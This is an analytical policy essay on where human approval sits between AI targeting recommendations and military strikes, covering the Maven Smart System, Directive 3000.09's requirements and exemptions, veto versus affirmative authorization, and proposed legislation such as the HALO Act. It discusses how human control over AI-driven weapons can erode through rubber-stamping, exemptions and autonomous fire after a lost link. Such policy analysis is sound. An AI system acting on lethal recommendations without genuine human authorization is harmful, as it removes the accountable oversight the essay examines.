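# Human Authorization of Force Informed by AI: Approval Gates, Qualified Commanders and DoD Directive 3000.09

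## Where human approval sits between an AI recommendation and a strike

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to search imagery and other intelligence for targets, rank them, and suggest which weapon to use against them. A person usually has to approve such a suggestion before a strike can happen. An authorization gate is the formal version of this step, a point in a targeting process that nothing can pass until an authorized person approves it. Gates existed before AI, and commanders have long approved target lists that their staffs drew up by hand. Software now does more of the work that comes before the gate, and does it faster.

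The best-documented American example is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, about ten times as many as they could have struck before they had it, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by the Washington think tank CSIS. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, wrote during the campaign that humans will "always make final decisions on what to shoot", a line quoted at the start of *Beyond Targeting*, a study of military decision software (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).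 Cooper and the witnesses can both be right, because whether approval ensures control depends on where in the process it falls and on what the approver can see and do at that moment.

### From detection to strike

US doctrine describes two routes to a strike. One, deliberate targeting, is for targets that a staff has time to plan for. Shashank Joshi of The Economist describes the process in Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), starting with a commander asking for options. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of places such as schools. A specialist matches targets to munitions, a lawyer advises the commander, and planners turn the result into a war plan and then into orders for particular units. When the prioritized list of targets is ready, the commander can approve it, reject it, or approve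 it with changes. For air strikes, the whole cycle takes about 72 hours, a timetable that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco trace to the Vietnam War.

Dynamic targeting handles targets that turn up too late for that cycle. *JP 3-60* (2018), the US Department of Defense's joint manual on targeting, divides it into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Planned targets go through the same steps on the day of the strike to check the earlier decisions, so under the manual, signing the target list is not the final review.

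In the find step, sensors pick up something that may be worth attacking, and staff decide whether to pursue it, keep looking, or drop it, perhaps adding it to the no-strike list. Sensors collect far more material than people can review. In 2022 the technology chief of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's imagery. Computer-vision models in Maven review the material first and draw a yellow box around each possible target.

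Fixing a target means confirming what it is and exactly where it is. This step should give staff a positive identification, a location accurate enough for a weapon, and an estimate of how long the target will stay vulnerable. The software helps by fusing drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents onto one map. At Cooper's headquarters, US Central Command, Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and Project Maven's founding director, recalls that before such tools, people spent 97 percent of their time collecting the data and 3 percent analyzing it.

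Tracking keeps sensors on the target until the attack has had its effect. If the track breaks, staff have to fix the target again and sometimes find it again. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, has described language models that take in thousands of computer-vision detections and pick out patterns over time.

The approval comes in the fourth step, which the manual calls "target". Operations staff first validate the target by checking it against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that state when, where and against whom a force may use its weapons. They choose a weapon, estimate the harm to nearby civilians, develop options and recommend one. Someone with target engagement authority, the power to approve an attack on that target, then decides. Maven's algorithm can propose and rank aircraft or launchers, and the user can compare them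 by time to strike, distance and fuel. A newer program, Agent Network, uses AI agents to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and give commanders options "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. (Since September 2025, "Department of War" has been a secondary name for the Department of Defense.) AI could also draft the plan. In a 2023 Palantir demonstration of features then in planning, an analyst asked an AI assistant about the battlefield, received proposed courses of action, and used the same window to start carrying out parts of the plan.

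Engagement follows approval. Someone issues the order, the firing unit has to receive and understand it, and identification continues throughout in case the scene has changed. In the assess step, analysts use sensor feeds displayed in Maven to determine whether the weapon hit and what it did. After a confirmed miss, a commander may authorize another attack, which sends a new recommendation to the approval gate.

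Human approval comes between "target" and "engage", after software has contributed to all four earlier steps. The approver sees the candidate targets that the models detected, descriptions the system compiled from multiple sources, and a ranked list of ways to strike each target. If the models miss a launcher, the approver may never see it.

The steps can also merge, and the person who approves a strike may be a pilot with a few seconds to decide rather than a general with a briefing book. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can complete the first five steps by itself, with what the US Department of Defense manual describes as "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process". For targets that will soon disappear, the manual advises commanders to settle as much as possible in advance and to delegate authority to whichever command post has the best information.

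### When a recommendation becomes an order

Maven is decision-support software, which informs people's choices and does not itself release a weapon. Pentagon policy treats it differently from a missile that picks its own target. Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons, does not apply to systems that are not weapon systems, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains. This line is less firm than it sounds because no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, as Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The technology has also been moving toward uses the directive does not cover. Trabucco and Larsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, describe a shift from AI as a tool inside individual weapons to AI in the planning and command of whole operations.

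The connections between the two kinds of system matter more than the definitions. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list six functions of a decision-support system: it takes in data, generates insights, lets users build their own displays, automates steps that carry out a decision, shares its information, and interfaces directly with other systems. Of these, the automation and the direct interfaces can carry a recommendation all the way to a gun. The Army's Maven connects to the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System, the software the Army and Marine Corps use to command their artillery. Maven draws information about the firing units from it and, "upon human approval", sends back target data and fire orders without anyone retyping them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco suggest that a similar link to the control system for Tomahawk cruise missiles could trigger the preparation of mission plans.

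Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that the same work used to take eight or nine systems, with people "literally moving detections left and right". That was slow, and retyping coordinates causes mistakes, but every transfer also put the target in front of a person who might notice a problem. Connecting the systems directly removes those accidental checks, so human review depends entirely on how the software implements "upon human approval". Its settings determine which account may press which button and what the program does if nobody presses it. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes a version of Maven that supports sending a request up the chain of command for approval before a strike. That route is a design choice, and users of such systems can redesign their workflows to run steps one after another or side by side.

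Official descriptions of Agent Network do not specify where human approval occurs. The Department of War states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. The CDAO, the Pentagon office that runs the program, gives its scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. Both statements can be true if a person approves something between the plan and the execution, but the announcement does not identify that person or the step. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reported continuing concerns about how the department will govern such agents.

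### Approval and veto

Affirmative authorization and veto control both keep a person involved, but they differ in what the program does when nobody responds. Affirmative authorization requires a person to deliberately approve the use of force before it happens, and silence or a lapsed timer never counts as consent. Under veto control, the system proceeds unless a person stops it.

Affirmative authorization and veto control can look identical on screen. They differ when the officer does nothing, perhaps because the radio link has dropped or forty other requests are waiting. The target may then get away under affirmative authorization, whereas under veto control the weapon fires at something no one has looked at.

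In 1978, the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out a ten-level scale of automation, which is reproduced in a briefing at GSAW (2020), a workshop on satellite ground systems. At level 1 the human does everything. At level 2 the computer offers options, and at level 3 it suggests one of them. At level 4 the computer selects an action and the human decides whether to perform it. At level 5 the computer performs the action itself if the human approves. At level 6 it performs the action unless the human stops it within a given time. The human's role then shrinks until level 10, where the human has none. An authorization gate can exist only at level 5 and below, because from level 6 up the computer can act without approval.

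Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, explains that the scale was a response to the popular idea that a system is either automated or not, and that its inventors never intended it as design guidance. The scale does work well when applied to one function at a time. Maven's ranking of launchers is around level 3 and its link to the artillery is at level 5, so a single number for the whole system would hide the step that matters most.

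Veto control is useful when defenses must react quickly. Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot, which defend ships and bases against incoming missiles and aircraft, can under defined conditions fire without a human triggering each shot, and militaries have accepted this for decades. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, exempts such time-critical defenses from its April 2026 proposal that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. A five-second window could belong at level 5 or level 6, depending on whether the weapon fires or holds when the time runs out.

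Sharkey (2018), in *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems*, finds it unacceptable for any weapon to give a human only a short time to veto an attack. Because the attack goes ahead unless someone intervenes, this undermines the legal presumptions that protect civilians. The law tells an attacker who is unsure whether a person is a civilian to assume that they are, but a veto timer lets the attack proceed despite that doubt. Sharkey also rejects having a program select the target and a human merely approve it, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available information should raise doubt. If Sharkey is right, affirmative authorization is necessary but not sufficient.

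### In, on and out of the loop

Most public debate uses looser terms than the directive. A human is "in the loop" when a weapon engages only targets that a human operator has selected, which the directive calls a semi-autonomous weapon system. A human is "on the loop" when the operator can monitor the weapon and halt its attack. A human is "out of the loop" when the weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, which is how the directive defines an autonomous weapon system. The Congressional Research Service notes that, contrary to a number of news reports, US policy does not prohibit such weapons. Defense One's statement that policy still requires humans to select all targets may well describe how Central Command works, but it is hard to reconcile with the written policy.

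These labels record whether a person selects the target, can stop the attack, or does neither, but not how the person selected the target. A "fire and forget" missile has a human in the loop if an operator chose its target, whether the operator studied that target for a week or accepted the first one on a ranked list.

The Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which developed Maven through a series of exercises, used about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 in the Iraq war of 2003. Probasco reports that Army leaders hope units will make 1,000 decisions an hour, choosing some targets and dismissing others. If a cell of 20 met that goal and all of them did nothing but decide, each would have 72 seconds per target. A single commander approving everything would have 3.6 seconds. Both arrangements count as "in the loop". ARI argues that supervision "on the loop"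 turns into rubber-stamping under this sort of pressure, and it is not obvious why requiring a person to click "approve" would prevent that.

During the Iran campaign, a Tomahawk missile killed 175 people at a girls' school in Minab. The Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that the building had once belonged to the Iranian military base next door and was fenced off from it sometime between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. Defense One plausibly argues that targeting moved too fast for staff to verify, but more time would have helped only if somebody had used it to check the outdated record against newer imagery.

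### What the approver has to judge

This kind of checking is also a legal matter, because three duties in the law of war bear on anyone who approves an attack. Distinction means aiming only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians or civilian property. Proportionality means not attacking even a lawful target when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage expected. Precautions in attack means taking every feasible step to verify the target and to spare civilians, through the choice of weapon and timing and through warnings where circumstances permit. It also means calling off the attack if the target turns out to be the wrong one.

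Software helps unevenly with distinction, proportionality and precautions. It can label a vehicle as a truck rather than a bus, which is a start on distinction, but it cannot show who is using the truck. For proportionality, the US Department of Defense manual calls for an estimate of collateral damage for each weapon considered. The commander must weigh that estimate against how much destroying the target matters that day, which depends on what the campaign is for. The duty to take precautions continues after approval. An officer who approves a strike and turns to the next request cannot call it off when a family walks into view, so somebody else needs the means to stop it. A veto makes good sense at that stage, in addition to the earlier approval.

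Opinions differ on how to make sure that someone actually exercises this judgment. Current US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and lets the amount of human involvement vary with the weapon and the situation. Some people want a statute requiring a named commander to approve each attack before it goes ahead. Others think the control that matters comes earlier, when commanders set limits on a system's targets, area and duration of operation. An international campaign wants a rule that binds all states, and some 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organizations are calling for an outright ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

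## What Directive 3000.09 requires, and the case for a flexible standard

The United States already follows the flexible standard. The rule is in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued the first version in November 2012, and Kathleen Hicks approved the current one in January 2023, when she held the same job. The directive is an internal order that binds everyone in the department, including the services that buy weapons and the commanders who use them, but Congress did not pass it and the department can rewrite it.

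The directive's purpose is narrower than the debate around it. According to the Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, the directive aims to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning attacks on people or objects that commanders and operators did not intend as targets. This describes a missile that veers onto the wrong truck more clearly than a commander who approves a strike on the wrong truck because software ranked it first.

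### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The directive classifies weapons by what the operator still has to do, regardless of how sophisticated the software is. Autonomous weapons, which need no further operator input once activated, include "operator-supervised" ones that a person can override. Semi-autonomous weapons are meant to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

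A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. So an operator who sends a missile after that formation is using a semi-autonomous weapon. If the operator instead sends a drone to attack any tank of a certain model it finds, the weapon is autonomous, even though a person chose the model.

A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, cue them to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and home in, as long as the operator keeps control of the decision to select targets. Fire-and-forget missiles whose seekers lock on after launch also qualify if crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that the seeker will detect only the chosen target.

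### Human judgment, testing and training

The department must design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive's glossary defines even minor terms such as "operating state", but not "appropriate" or "human judgment". The directive is more specific about the work meant to make that judgment possible.

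The directive requires realistic tests of each weapon against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get more input from the operator before continuing. This requirement is the closest the directive comes to an authorization gate, and it applies only when an attack cannot stay within its limits. Testers must also check that later software changes have not degraded critical safety features. The standard is an acceptable level of risk, and according to the glossary, minimizing failure does not mean never engaging a target.

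The controls must show a trained operator which actions the operator has to take and which the weapon will take by itself. They must also give clear feedback on the system's status and a clear way to turn its functions on and off. The services must certify that operators have been trained in the system's capabilities and procedures, so that they can exercise the appropriate level of judgment. The services don't have to certify commanders and only have to provide training and doctrine that let them understand what the system can and cannot do.

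Since 2023 the directive has also applied the department's five AI Ethical Principles, which the secretary of defense adopted in February 2020, to AI in weapons. "Responsible" means personnel use appropriate judgment and care and remain responsible for how they develop and use AI. "Equitable" means they take deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias. "Traceable" requires the relevant staff to understand the technology and be able to audit its methods and data sources. "Reliable" AI has well-defined uses and is tested for them throughout its life. "Governable" AI can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can deactivate it if it behaves in unintended ways. The ability to deactivate AI is a form of veto, but none of the five principles requires anyone's approval before a strike.

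### The senior reviews, the exemptions and the waiver

Every weapon is subject to the department's ordinary purchasing rules and a legal review. An autonomous weapon outside the exempt categories also needs two rounds of approval, each by three senior officials.

Before formal development begins, the approvers are the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They verify that the design gives people the means to exercise appropriate judgment, keeps attacks within the intended time and area, accounts for risks to anything that is not a target, and minimizes failures. Plans for testing and for following the AI principles must be in place, and a preliminary legal review must be complete.

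Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering as an approver. The officials verify that the controls, doctrine and training have been shown to let people exercise judgment, that the tests covered realistic conditions, and that programmers can correct unintended behavior quickly. Someone must also be monitoring for changes in the environment, the data or the way troops use the weapon. A modified version needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved.

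Four categories are exempt from these senior reviews:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work as autonomous ones.
- Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases with people on them, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against attacks that come too fast or in too great a number. They may target only materiel.
- Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against materiel.
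- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some kinds of electronic attack.

An exempt weapon must still meet the rules on judgment, testing, controls and training. Purchasing guidance must also require officials to document why a weapon is exempt, which they should do before development and again before fielding.

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the officials who conduct the senior reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them. The waiver does not cover the basic policy on human judgment, which is in a different paragraph. A weapon whose reviews are waived must therefore still allow appropriate judgment, but the three officials no longer have to verify that it does.

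### What the 2023 reissue changed

The department played down the changes. In an official news story, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, Garamone (2023) reported that the core of the directive was unchanged. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters that under department rules a directive must be reissued, updated or cancelled every ten years. The trade publication Breaking Defense reported that the directive had grown from 15 pages to 24. The additions included a flowchart and a permanent working group to advise on reviews. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security said the old version had required a review without explaining how to start one.

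A comparison with the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) shows some changes of substance too.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Senior reviewers | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, technology and logistics; chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretaries for policy and for research (development) or acquisition (fielding); vice chairman |
| What testing must achieve | "Ensure" the weapon works as anticipated | Give "sufficient confidence" that it does |
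| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other constraints |
| Exempt local defense | On site or on board; no human targets | Also over a network from elsewhere; materiel targets only |
| Defense of uncrewed vehicles | Needs senior review | Exempt, against materiel |
| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not select new targets | No separate rule |
| Waiver of legal review | Not allowed | No stated exception |
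| Systems that are not weapons | Not mentioned | Expressly excluded |

The rule on lost communications matters most for authorization. The 2012 directive required a semi-autonomous weapon on a drone to be designed so that, if its link failed, it would not start attacking targets that no authorized person had selected. This made affirmative authorization a design requirement. The current definitions cover most of the same cases, because a drone designed to choose its own targets when jammed has an autonomous mode and loses its exemption from review. But officials can approve such a drone after review, whereas the old rule prohibited the design outright. The waiver change matters less than it appears to, because a separate paragraph still requires a legal review of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, and the waiver does not apply to that paragraph.

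The wider exemptions have drawn the most criticism. Zachary Kallenborn of George Mason University told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" is "doing a ton of work" in the exemption for uncrewed vehicles. A robot carrying supplies could have an autonomous gun to protect itself, wander near enemy tanks and open fire without any senior official having reviewed the weapon. The exemption could apply because tanks count as materiel, even with people inside. Breaking Defense also read the networked-defense exemption as letting a weapon fire after its remote supervisor has lost contact. That is possible, but an operator-supervised weapon must be designed to let an operator step in and end an attack, so a system that routinely lost its operator would be hard to fit into the exemption.

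### No duty to approve each attack

The directive does not require a person to approve each engagement. Its policy sentence covers how weapons are designed, and a weapon can allow judgment that nobody exercises on a given day. That judgment is over "the use of force", which may mean a single shot or a decision to send out fifty drones for the afternoon. By the directive's definition, an autonomous weapon needs no human intervention after activation, and the senior reviews exist so that officials can approve such weapons.

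The Congressional Research Service reads the directive the same way. It takes human judgment over the use of force to mean broader involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not manual control of it. In this sense, a commander exercises judgment by studying an area, concluding that only enemy vehicles are there and releasing a weapon to find and destroy them. Nobody has to look at each vehicle before the weapon strikes it.

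The directive requires anyone who authorizes, directs or operates one of these weapons to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement. The rules of engagement may well require approval for each strike in a particular campaign, but any such gate comes from the commander's orders and can change with them. The directive does not specify who holds target engagement authority, what that person must see, or how long the decision should take.

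### Software that only recommends

The directive applies only to weapon systems, a term it leaves to the department's dictionary of military terms to define. A program that recommends targets therefore falls under the directive only if officials consider it part of a weapon system.

A program at headquarters might rank possible targets, and a staff officer might copy the top twenty into a briefing. The program does not release weapons, so on an ordinary reading it is not a weapon system, and the directive's requirements for testing, controls and operator training do not apply to it. The law of war still binds the commander who acts on the briefing. The AI Ethical Principles cover the department's AI capabilities in general, so they should also apply to the program, but they are much less detailed than the directive's testing rules.

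If the same program is connected to a weapon that a person fires, whether the directive applies depends on the ammunition. The directive excludes unguided munitions, so it doesn't cover a howitzer that fires ordinary shells at the top-ranked target. It also excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as laser-guided ones. It covers a missile that homes in by itself as a semi-autonomous weapon, whose makers must test it and train its operators, though it needs no senior review. It is much less clear whether they must also test the ranking program. The directive lists "cuing potential targets to operators" and "prioritizing selected targets" among the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon. If the code that does this runs inside the launcher, the testing rules apply. If it runs on a server at headquarters and sends its results to the launcher, officials can treat it as a separate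 system that is not a weapon.

It is also unclear who has selected the target. The directive defines target selection as identifying a target "for engagement". A program that picks one building out of thousands and recommends a strike on it comes very close to doing this. Still, the weapon remains semi-autonomous as long as the operator keeps control over the decision, even if the operator considers it only briefly.

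Every duty in the directive clearly applies to a weapon that selects its own targets after activation. Unless the weapon is exempt or has a waiver, it needs six signatures before it can be fielded, but no one has to approve its individual targets.

The directive thus applies the most scrutiny to weapons that involve people least, which makes sense if the main danger is a weapon that malfunctions after launch. It does little about a person who approves bad recommendations too quickly. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software kill chain as a weapon system in its own right and updating the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon accordingly. Officials could close much of the gap with a smaller change, by counting a ranking program as part of any weapon it feeds. The combination would be semi-autonomous and still exempt from senior review, but somebody would have to test the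 rankings under realistic conditions and train people to use them.

### Why "appropriate" is not one fixed level

Defenders of the flexible standard can argue that no single approval rule suits both missile defense and planned strikes. A missile that flies at 300 meters a second and first appears on a ship's radar 15 kilometers away will hit in 50 seconds. If ten arrive together, an officer who has to approve each interception has five seconds for each, and has to judge only whether the object is a missile. An officer deciding whether to strike an apartment building where an enemy commander might be staying may have hours, but has to consider who else lives there and how much the commander matters. A rule strict enough for that decision could delay the ship's defenses until it is sunk, while it would be reckless to approve the strike under a rule loose enough for missile defense.

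A US government white paper of August 2018, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, argues that "appropriate" is flexible because "there is not a fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" for every context. The right level can differ between weapons, domains such as sea and land, types of warfare, operational situations, and even functions of the same weapon. For example, many people think a human should choose a missile's target, but few think a human should steer the missile in its last two seconds. A single required level for the whole weapon would be wrong for one of these functions.

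Soldiers who distrust autonomous weapons also draw distinctions of this kind. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, thinks such weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in structured airspace. Ramos argues that they cannot replace a person in close combat on the ground, because a figure in a window might be hanging laundry or getting ready to shoot. Ramos wants people to keep making lethal decisions there, which the directive does not guarantee, but the white paper relies on the same contrast between air and ground combat.

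Ramos's own experience also suggests that human approval may not be enough. In Afghanistan in 2009, Ramos led a Ranger platoon whose snipers and machine-gun team both reported enemy movement, while radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. Ramos authorized them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. A trained leader had made the decision immediately before the shots and took responsibility for it at once, but the decision was wrong because all the information pointed the same way. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions might have helped. A March 2018 US white paper likewise argued that automated identification and targeting can make strikes more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians. If that is right for some weapons, a rule that always requires more human control could lead to more deaths.

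Jamming is another problem for a fixed rule. A weapon that needs approval for every shot has to hold fire when its communications link fails, so an enemy who can jam the link can stop it from firing. Holding fire is probably the right outcome for a strike deep in a city, but it is a poor one for a battery that protects a base from a salvo of rockets.

A flexible standard can also demand more than a fixed one. If a law requires a person to approve each strike, an operator can comply on paper by rubber-stamping. Reviewers applying Directive 3000.09 could reject an arrangement that makes rubber-stamping likely, because they have to verify that the controls and training allow people to exercise judgment. I think this is the best argument for the directive's wording, though it depends on reviewers who look closely at how people will use the system and are willing to reject it.

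### Whether anyone can enforce it

The obvious objection is that the directive doesn't define "appropriate," so nobody can enforce it. If the word means whatever suits the weapon and the mission, officials who want the weapon can decide that its level of human judgment is appropriate, and outsiders have no fixed standard for showing that they are wrong. Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told Breaking Defense that the directive is "not a policy of self-restraint" and makes it easier for the United States to develop autonomous weapons.

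Supporters of a flexible standard reply that armies apply undefined standards all the time. The proportionality rule uses the word "excessive" without giving a number, and military lawyers advise on it every day. Such terms gain meaning when specific people have to apply them to specific facts and sign the result. The directive sets up such a process by requiring three named officials to verify a list of points, most of which are easier to check than "appropriate". For example, a test can show whether a weapon stays inside its assigned area, and an inspector can find out whether operators understand the screen.

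This works only if the reviews happen, and the public has little reason to be confident that they do. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the department had never required a weapon to undergo the senior review. Either no program had met the conditions, or some had received waivers. In 2023 a Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the department could not comment on the review process for any particular weapon (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). The department was still disclosing little in June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Some secrecy is reasonable, since the details of a review could help an enemy defeat the weapon. But someone outside the program needs to see a few past decisions, because those decisions give the standard its meaning.

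The reply therefore holds for weapons that the three officials review. For exempt weapons it depends on paperwork inside the purchasing system, and for waived weapons it depends on the deputy secretary's decision. It does not hold for a ranking program at headquarters, because the directive does not require anyone to decide what level of judgment would be appropriate there.

### Where policy stands in December 2026

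Executive policy in 2026 has emphasized speed and added little about human judgment. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy on January 9. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) quote passages including "speed wins" and "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Those passages concern how quickly the department adopts AI and set no standard for the person who approves a strike.

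On June 5 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", and it ordered annual reviews after that. The memorandum requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which covers supervision but not prior approval. The phrase "human judgment" does not appear in the public text. "Human oversight" appears once, in a complaint that America's competitors show little regard for it. The memorandum does keep commanders accountable, but in a sentence about civil liberties and privacy that does not require them to approve strikes. A planned classified annex may go further.

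A week later Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid update. He asked how the department would limit those risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment.

The 90 days ran out on September 3. As of early December, the department does not appear to have published a new version, and the January 2023 text is the latest known to the public. An unpublished revision may exist. The fiscal 2024 NDAA requires the department to tell the congressional defense committees about any change within 30 days and explain why it was made, but does not require the department to publish it.

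Meanwhile, the department is preparing to use many more of the weapons the directive governs. On September 30, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a November 30 memo set October 1, 2027, as the date for the command to begin initial operations. According to the memo, its mission is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" quickly. The milestones Vincent reports include guidance to the joint force, new career fields for robotics and talks with Congress about authorities, but not a revised directive.

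Congress has so far mainly required the department to report what it does, although both chambers' drafts of the fiscal 2027 NDAA would go further. Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 NDAA requires the department to notify the defense committees in writing within 30 days of granting a waiver under the directive. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon or technology and estimate how long the waiver will last. It must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. An earlier law requires annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including those with waivers.

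Basumallik and colleagues point out that the department need not send another notice if a waiver outlasts the estimate, so a waiver that begins as an emergency measure could continue for years without prompting new questions. A larger limit is that only weapons that need a senior review can need a waiver. The department can therefore connect a new target-ranking program to its artillery without requesting a waiver, and section 1061 would not require it to tell Congress.

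## The case for a legal duty of approval by a named commander

Section 1061 requires the department to report its waivers, but Congress could also require the human decision by law. The best argument for doing so is that the officials whom Directive 3000.09 restrains also control it. The secretary of defense can have the directive rewritten, and the deputy secretary can waive its senior reviews. A statute would bind both until Congress changed it.

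In 2023 the Department of Defense dropped the directive's separate rule on drones that lose communications. If the rule had been in a statute, both chambers of Congress would have had to vote to drop it, and somebody would have had to explain in public why drones no longer needed it.

A department that can suspend its own approval rule will be most tempted to do so when a war is going badly and targets outnumber the officers available to review them, because approval is most burdensome then. That is also the worst time to relax the rule, since tired officers working at that pace are more likely to make mistakes.

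Supporters of a statute also want each attack to have a named approver. An analyst, a software company, a lawyer and a battery commander may all have handled the same target, and after a bad strike each can blame the others. The law of war already holds commanders responsible for the attacks they order. A duty to approve would add a record, made before the strike, of who approved it. Officers who must put their names on that record also have a reason to check the intelligence first, for example by asking how old the imagery is.

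Courts rarely second-guess military operations, so most enforcement would come from elsewhere. Congress could hold hearings or withhold money, and auditors could check the records. A military lawyer could also tell a general that a procedure is illegal, which carries more weight than saying it goes against policy.

Members of Congress, mostly Democrats, introduced at least six bills on military AI in 2026. The bills from Senator Adam Schiff and Representative Don Beyer come closest to requiring a named person's approval, but neither states that duty plainly.

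### The HALO Act

Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act (S. 4697), in the U.S. Senate on June 8. The bill would require the secretary to identify a "designated commander" for every system it covers. That commander would be accountable for "each engagement or class of engagements", however much AI contributed to choosing the target, and "shall exercise ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force".

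The bill's "shall exercise" is much stronger than the directive, which requires only that weapons allow people to exercise judgment. But the phrase "class of engagements" weakens the duty. A commander could study a plan to destroy every mobile launcher in a valley, sign it on Monday, and be the accountable officer on Friday when a weapon hits a launcher that nobody looked at. The bill's exemption for fast defenses suggests a stricter reading. It applies when there is too little time for "individual human authorization of each engagement", and it would make little sense if the bill did not expect that authorization in other cases. The bill should state this central duty directly so that military lawyers don't have to infer it from an exemption.

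The designated commander is the "highest ranking commissioned officer" in the chain of command with authority over the weapon. Taken literally, this could mean a four-star officer far from the strike, who may not be the right person to judge it.

The HALO Act is clearer about what happens when a system reaches the limits of its orders. Each system would have limits on its actions, targets, area and time, which it could not widen "without explicit human authorization". A drone sent to attack launchers in one valley could not follow a launcher into the next valley just because nobody objected. The designated commander would have to carry out an independent review before the system used force against previously unauthorized targets or materially expanded its target set or area. Under the directive, a weapon that cannot stay within its limits may break off the engagement or get more input from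 its operator. The bill would require it to stop until both the operator and a commander have evaluated the problem.

Some of the drafting needs to be fixed. The list of actions that require the commander's review includes actions "contravening applicable law", which wrongly implies that a review could make them lawful. Schiff presumably wants the system to stop and ask when an action might be unlawful. The exemption for fast defenses covers systems used only against incoming munitions, provided that death or serious injury is not a foreseeable result. The next item on the exempt list is just "unmanned aircraft systems", which exempts drones themselves, though it was probably meant to exempt defenses against them.

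The bill also brings back the 2012 rule on lost communications and extends it to autonomous weapons. If the link to an uncrewed platform fails or degrades, the weapon may not select and engage targets unless an authorized operator has "previously selected" them. The bill lists "general classes or specific types of targets" among the possible selections, so an operator could choose a model of tank before launch, and a jammed drone could keep hunting for tanks of that model. A stricter reading, that the operator must have picked out the particular tank, is also possible because the list includes "individual targets". The two readings would require very different drones, and a manufacturer would need to know which one is the law.

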